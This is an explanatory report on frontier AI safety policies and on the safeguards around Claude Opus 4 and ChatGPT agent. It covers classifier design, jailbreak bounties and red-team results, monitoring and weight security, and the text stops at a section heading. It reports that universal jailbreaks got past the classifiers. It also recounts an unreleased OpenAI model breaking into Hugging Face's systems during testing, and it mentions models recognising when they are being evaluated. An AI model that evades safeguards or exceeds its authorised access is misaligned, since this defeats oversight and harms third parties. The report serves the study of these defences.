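# Safety measures on frontier AI models released with heightened safeguards

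## Why some models are released with extra safeguards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Since May 2025, developers have released some of them with heightened safeguards, which are protections added because a model has reached, or may have reached, a set level of dangerous capability. In most cases, the concern is that the model could give serious help with making biological or chemical weapons, or could assist or carry out cyberattacks. The protections range from filters that block certain answers to rules that let only vetted organisations use the model. Most of the releases come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

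All three developers have policies that define capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists eight that set conditions for halting development.

In rough outline, the developer first describes a way a model could lead to mass harm, such as by giving a person with some laboratory training step-by-step help with a known pathogen. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm possible, and sets this ability as the threshold. Before release, staff run proxy tests for the ability, often on a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. If the results reach a preset score, or experts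 judge that the model is close to the threshold, the developer makes the protections tied to that threshold a condition of release. It then tests the protections, and a senior executive or committee decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Companies adopted these policies voluntarily. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used such frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

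### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. GovAI describes the policy as pairing levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and says Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the protections in time. Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under ASL-2, which required training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 sets stricter deployment and security standards, which Anthropic designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

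The relevant threshold for ASL-3 in 2025 was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

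In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, with the stated aim of keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. It dropped the old pledge to pause. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, a clarification in April added only that the company remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Outsiders can therefore examine more published reasoning than before, but fewer consequences follow automatically from a test result.

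In Anthropic's 2026 thresholds for weapons, CB-1 covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, so the definition used to measure a model's dangerous capability changed during the year. A model reaches a separate threshold for AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The latest version listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, dated 8 July 2026.

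### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework defines two levels of capability in each of three fields. High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while Critical capability introduces a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

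| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to tools, completes the whole production cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, either by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model finds and builds working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal alone |
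| AI self-improvement | The model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For High self-improvement, the prescribed measure is security. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

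An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. That model, as GPT-6 Astra, became the first to receive the rating. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite eleven days later, saying that the document, which mostly dated from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for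 frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. No new Preparedness Framework appears among the posts of 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum a model must be able to do to open a main route to severe harm. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out five:

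- The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model gives people of low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale.
- The cyber level applies when a model gives that degree of help with high-impact attacks.
- The harmful-manipulation level, which Google DeepMind labels exploratory, applies when a model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.
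- The research-acceleration level applies when use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
- The research-automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

The April version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One level covers weapons, and the other covers a model that is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it will undermine human control.

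Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, so that staff can prepare before a model reaches one. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The company may consider the state of the market in that argument, because its own release adds less risk if rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker protections. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment if it announces the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

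Company staff apply the definitions, which contain words such as "substantial" and "severe" that no test score can settle. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the lower tier but describes the section on governance as thin and external accountability as limited. That criticism has merit because the section names internal reviews and escalation procedures without identifying who makes the final decision.

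### Protection before the threshold is known to be crossed

When a developer releases a model, it often does not know whether the model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds describe what people could do in the real world with the model's help, which nobody can safely test in full. Staff instead use substitutes such as question sets, laboratory exercises and simulated attacks. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of these tests as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to elicit what the same model can do.

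In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the higher standard if a model had crossed a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model needed it. The company said it also wanted to develop and refine the protections before it depended on them. It kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

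Adding unneeded protections is also easier to correct than omitting necessary ones. Unneeded protections slow the service a little and block some legitimate users, but the developer can lift them. If the developer omits protections that turn out to be necessary, it cannot take back the help that someone has already received from the model.

An ASL-3 label means that Anthropic could not rule out a danger, but it does not prove that the danger exists. Ruling out a danger gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but conceded that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage rather than rely on that judgement alone.

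### Two dangers, and two things to protect

Misuse means that a person uses the model to do harm, while misalignment here means that the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. Protections against misuse can be useless against misalignment. For example, checking a customer's identity does not stop a model from breaking out of a test environment while working for its own developer.

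OpenAI accepts different arguments for misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it can try to show that users cannot get dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, it can argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would detect and stop harmful actions, or that the surrounding system gives it no means to carry them out.

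An example of the second danger occurred in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI concluded in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal uses in which a model operates tools.

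Developers also protect the deployed service and the model's weights. The service is the website or programming interface through which customers reach the model, and the weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Securing the weights also guards against misalignment, since a model might try to copy itself to outside computers.

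How much security is enough is a matter of judgement. Google DeepMind grades security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. For its weapons and cyber thresholds it recommends level 2 plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and it reserves levels 3 and 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but thinks that defenders can adapt and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard must protect against.

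### The kinds of safeguard

Refusal training is a model-level safeguard that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The other kinds are system-level safeguards, which work outside the model's own behaviour. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or internal activity as harmful or harmless and can trigger a block. Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning users who break the developer's rules. Restricted access limits the model, or its most dangerous abilities, to people and organisations that the developer has vetted. Monitoring means reviewing conversations or actions for misuse by the customer or steps by the model that its user did not authorise. Weight security protects the model's files from theft, for instance by capping how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, so that copying such large files takes long enough for someone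 to notice.

Developers stack these measures because each one sometimes fails. A jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent, may get past the refusal training but still be caught by a classifier. If it gets past both, a slower and more thorough monitor may find the conversation afterwards, and the developer can close the account. The layers help less when they share a weakness, so a list of safeguards doesn't show how well they work together.

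### The kinds of test, and how to read the results

In the simplest test, staff send the model a fixed set of prompts and count how often it responds safely. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes its approach after each failure. In human red-teaming, specialists try to defeat the safeguards as a real adversary would. A bug bounty pays members of the public or invited researchers for weaknesses they report. Outside evaluators are organisations that test the model or its safeguards independently. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

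Testing with fixed prompts takes little effort and makes models comparable, but it gives little evidence of how a model would withstand an attacker who keeps trying. In 2025, OpenAI abandoned a similar shortcut, rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, which it called a flawed approach. It proposed measuring each safeguard directly, for example by how much effort red-teamers need to succeed and how quickly staff can fix a known jailbreak. Tests for misalignment have a further weakness, known as evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use.

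Recall and the false-positive rate describe how well a classifier or monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. If 100 bags with knives pass through an airport scanner and it flags 95, its recall is 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Making a detector more sensitive usually raises both numbers. Even a small false-positive rate matters in a large service. At a rate of one in a thousand, ten million harmless requests produce ten thousand wrongful flags.

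Recall alone can still be misleading, because attackers look for a gap and reuse it rather than sending a random sample of harmful requests. In the biological case, developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Making a weapon takes many steps, so someone who can get only one forbidden answer is still far from finishing. Anthropic therefore designed its ASL-3 deployment measures to stop universal jailbreaks and long chains of assistance, not to stop every narrower jailbreak or withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

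## Claude Opus 4: classifiers against help with biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 as a precaution because of its test results. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests used as proxies for weapons work, including tests on acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next standard up.

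The strongest protections at first covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic believed made up the vast majority of the risk. The commentary *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* noted that the attacks reported by the research group FAR and a jailbreaker known as Pliny concerned chemical weapons, so they fell outside those protections.

### The attacker Anthropic planned for

Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere how a model might help someone with basic technical training, the kind of person CBRN-3 describes. It keeps the detailed scenarios secret, but in outline, the work takes weeks or months, requires knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to include at least one step where people get stuck. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that a non-expert would need to ask the model dozens of questions over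 that time.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study behind the main safeguard, sets out what serious help would require. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them. They must also cover nearly all the steps and be specific enough to act on. A universal jailbreak would produce answers that meet all three requirements.

Sharma and colleagues used a process of N steps to illustrate an attacker's need for many answers. Their most successful attacker had obtained detailed answers to six of ten test questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. In the simplest version of the calculation, partial answers are worthless and the steps are independent, so the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. For twenty steps it is about 0.004%. Most of that drop comes from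 the assumption of independence. Someone who finds a method that works at one step will use it at the next, and can try again after a refusal. Sharma and colleagues therefore present the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

Anthropic's own doubt about the scenario is that a person might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out over months without further help. The company could not say how likely this was and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis.

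### How the classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers start from a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For Opus 4, staff sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly permitted ones, and ones that could be legitimate but bear on the weapons scenarios. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues considered it essential to list permitted uses too, because this limits how many harmless requests the classifiers refuse.

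A version of Claude trained without refusals then writes questions that span the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker generates others. Staff also add harmless questions from outside contractors. Because the process starts from a written list, Anthropic can respond to a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

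Anthropic uses this material to train two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set limit. During training, the classifier has to predict the whole answer's label from every partial version, which rewards it for recognising harm early. Partway through training, the designers shift from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far, because in real use the system cannot undo a decision to stop.

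### The tests of 2025

Anthropic tested two versions of the classifiers in the study. The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that drew out answers to ten prohibited questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level, though many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers.

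The prototype was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The test also revealed an ordinary software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from that bug.

The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted uses and looser limits. Anthropic tested Claude with and without these classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing required by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

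The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of prompts, since nobody adapted their attacks to this version during the test. The 0.38-point difference in refusals was not statistically significant. It amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic used to measure it.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000 and later estimated that each had needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

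The conditions favoured the attackers. They could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real weapon-maker could find out only by trying the instructions, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, a determined group could put in 50 hours of skilled work. The challenge therefore shows that universal jailbreaks are still possible, though it supports the view that classifiers make them hard to find.

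Anthropic also argued that the successful jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, because they contained less of the relevant detail than an unguarded model's answers. In its figures, this is true for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher (4.8 against 4.4). Anthropic conceded that the participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

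### What Anthropic checked before release

Anthropic warned that the classifiers on Opus 4 might be less robust than the ones the public had attacked, because they were smaller and designed to have a lower false-positive rate. Before release, it tested how they dealt with known attacks and how much dangerous biology they covered.

A biology expert wrote 25 questions of the kind an attacker would ask, and staff disguised them with known jailbreak methods to make about 10,000 prompts. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. The new classifiers also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of attempted attacks.

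The coverage results were more mixed. The classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, but only 64.6% of those based on WMDP and 72.3% of those based on the Virology Capabilities Test, two published sets of questions on hazardous science. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the published sets because they exclude the most dangerous questions. That is a fair reason for a lower score, but it also means that the figures depend on a secret definition of what the classifiers should block, which outsiders cannot check.

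Anthropic also tried to measure how much a jailbreak helps a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical training but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak showed no statistically significant advantage over the group with internet search, even though it had three days and the others had two.

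Groups of eight are too small to show that the jailbreak gave no help. Anthropic concluded only that this jailbreak made the model's answers much worse, and it warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Blocking rates of 95% or 99% are the share of attacks that the classifiers stop. Hardly anyone using a public service attempts an attack, so a flag is less likely to indicate a real one than those rates might suggest.

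In an invented example, users hold 1,000,000 conversations, 10 of which are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall catches 9.5 of the 10 on average. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless conversations, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.001%.

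Such a classifier can still be worth using to block answers, because it stops nearly all the harmful conversations and interrupts one harmless conversation in a thousand, usually with little inconvenience to the user. But biologists may meet refusals that most customers never see. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic recorded a false-positive rate of 17.9% for one of its classifiers, and 21.5% after retraining it against new jailbreaks.

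Human reviewers would have to read about 1,010 conversations to find nine or ten harmful ones, which would take 84 hours at five minutes per conversation. If Anthropic automatically banned every flagged account, and each conversation came from a different person, it would ban about 105 innocent users for every guilty one.

A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it also has 95% recall and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless conversations it receives. It would pass on about nine harmful conversations and ten harmless ones, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, so the second adds little if the same disguise gets past both.

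Outsiders do not know what share of conversations is harmful, but it is not zero. In a September 2026 Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked bad actors from doing research that could have led to biological weapons.

### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of Anthropic's system that checks in two stages. The old design checked prompts and answers separately, and further testing had shown that attackers could exploit this. The first change was a new "exchange classifier" that checks each part of an answer together with the prompt. It roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious jailbreaks, but it cost 50% more to run.

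Cunningham and colleagues reduce the compute needed by adding a first stage that uses little of it. This stage screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to another check, not a refusal, so the designers can make this stage very sensitive.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies the main model's internal values by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a harm score. The main model already computes these values to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the designers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. On live traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times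 the probe's score to 0.45 times the second-stage classifier's score. The combination did better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The comparison below counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
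|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for the comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is clear. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computing used for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

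The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that answered all eight questions. The same number of attempts would have produced three or four high-risk jailbreaks at the earlier design's rate, and one or two at the two-stage version's rate. These counts are so small that luck could explain much of the difference. Anthropic also advertised an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% refusal rate in the original study. Compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less often.

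No bounty participant found a method that got answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version without the probe. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding matters more than any of these rates because it shows that stronger attackers may succeed even when bounty participants find no universal jailbreak. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the system.

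Anthropic has kept replacing the classifiers since. In an October 2026 update, it mentioned bounties between April and September for breaking three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. It also mentioned a new automated red-teaming system, which it had compared with the bounties.

### Finding and closing the gaps

Anthropic expected people to get past the classifiers, so it added ways to notice when they do. Offline monitoring checks conversations afterward. It can use larger and slower classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer, but it cannot stop the conversation it examines. Its results show how often the real-time classifiers fail, which jailbreaks people use, and how many harmless requests the system blocks. Rules on privacy and data retention limit what the monitoring can cover.

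The bug bounty pays outsiders to look for the same failures. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company ran a first round before the release, testing the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards of up to $25,000. It moved the participants to Opus 4 on launch day. At launch, rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how universal and detailed the jailbreak was. Anthropic calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. By March 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

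The bounty works only if reporting a jailbreak pays better than selling it, and Anthropic committed to watching for signs that it does not. Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. The agreement keeps working methods from spreading, but it also means outsiders must rely on Anthropic to learn what participants found and how fast the company responded.

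Threat intelligence contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks being sold. They also look for leaked access keys, particularly those of organisations that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers.

Once staff know of a jailbreak, they can retrain the classifiers against it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this takes. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 variations on each kind, and retrained an input classifier on the results. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind and by more than 15 for altered versions, with hardly any more refusals of harmless requests. They assumed that someone had already spotted the jailbreak.

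Anthropic repeated the exercise with about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same red-teaming, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would. Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days, but said that attacks needing a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to fix.

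Some customers, such as researchers who work with dangerous organisms, have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt them from certain classifiers after checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage rules. It keeps monitoring exempted customers and can switch the classifiers back on. Someone could also use an exemption to bypass the whole system, by deceiving Anthropic during vetting or stealing an exempted customer's access key.

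These measures outlasted Opus 4. Anthropic listed the same set in its Risk Report of February 2026.

### Protecting the weights

These safeguards don't constrain anyone who steals the model's weights, so the ASL-3 security standard addresses theft. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, most of them established practice at other security-conscious companies. The unusual one is a limit on outgoing bandwidth. For example, a hypothetical two-terabyte file would take about half an hour to send at one gigabyte per second, but more than two days at ten megabytes per second. That gives security systems more time to detect the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so this protection was not fully in place at launch.

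Two-party authorisation prevents one employee, or one stolen account, from reaching the weights alone. Anyone who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a time. Company computers run only approved programs. Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature, and Claude helps review routine changes.

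Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the controls and suggested improvements, and penetration testers simulate attacks on the company. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range expected under the standard. The company also holds general security certifications such as ISO 27001. These facts describe effort and design but include no measured result, such as how often simulated attackers reached the model weights.

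The standard covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, because Anthropic reasons that a model at this level should not add much to what such attackers can already do. It also excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic removed this group from the standard in the month of the release. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic relies on controls to stop them, but the standard does not require those controls to be sufficient.

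### Whether the protections were sufficient

Anthropic's policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, published in redacted form, Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter interpretations, such as a duty to guard against every route or to block the main ones completely. It argued that when it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that the commitment was to end that situation. Anthropic therefore both defined the standard and judged whether it had met it. It acknowledged this and explained that nobody could yet give a well-founded numerical estimate of the risk.

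It then considered seven ways an attacker might get help from the model. The most important was a publicly known universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers largely intact. Anthropic forecast that one would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year. The periods without a working jailbreak are a serious obstacle for someone who needs steady help for months, especially if each jailbreak also weakens the answers, but much less of one for someone who can save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak works.

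The other routes were a jailbreak that the attacker finds and keeps private, a jailbreak bought on the black market, abuse of a customer's exemption, theft of the weights by the attacker, theft by someone else who then spreads a copy, and harmless-looking questions whose answers together provide dangerous help. Anthropic considered each unlikely. Its case on private jailbreaks depends on bounty hunters and other red-teamers finding the same method before the attacker can use it much. The experts who broke the two-stage system where the bounty had failed are evidence against relying on that, since they show that skilled people with good tools can find jailbreaks that bounty hunters miss.

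Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker when a small amount of help is enough, and against weapons or methods outside the scenarios it had chosen. It expected some future attacks to get around the defences entirely and to require different ones. It also said more research was needed on how much a jailbreak reduces the help a model gives. If jailbreaks proved far more common than forecast, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice, and it would then consider more burdensome measures. Its claim that it would notice is the hardest of these to test, because any jailbreak that escaped the monitoring would also be missing from the count.

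Anthropic disclosed a later failure, unrelated to jailbreaks, in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had committed in 2025 to keep testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products, yet this gap lasted eleven months. The investor news service Webull reported that Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

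## ChatGPT agent: monitoring, bans and government testing

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, so its Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misuse before release. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside commentary, pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had relied on its safeguards, as well as the model's limits, to call a system safe.

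As with Opus 4, the decision was a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's previous models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several minor improvements could together push a model over it.

A version of ChatGPT agent without refusals scored higher than earlier models on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert. It did no better than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting. It answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio that depend on searching the scientific literature, while the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with it. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, but that it also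 made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back months. In cybersecurity it performed about as well as o3, below the High threshold.

### What OpenAI set out to block

OpenAI planned for two kinds of attacker. The first is the novice described in the High threshold, who wants to obtain or make a known biological threat. The second is an expert who wants help making or modifying one. OpenAI worked with outside specialists to map the stages an attacker would go through. They looked for steps that most attackers need, where failure would stop or badly delay the attacker and where AI would help most. Like Anthropic, OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

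OpenAI then wrote a policy that sorts biological content into categories. Weaponisation covers help that has hardly any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content is practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. A vaccine researcher might need this help as much as an attacker. Low-risk dual-use content is general explanation that would not directly enable laboratory work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for weaponisation and to give no detailed, actionable help with dual-use work.

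Because that policy blocks some legitimate scientists, OpenAI was building a trusted access programme. Vetted organisations in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but not to questions about weaponisation.

### The two-tier monitor

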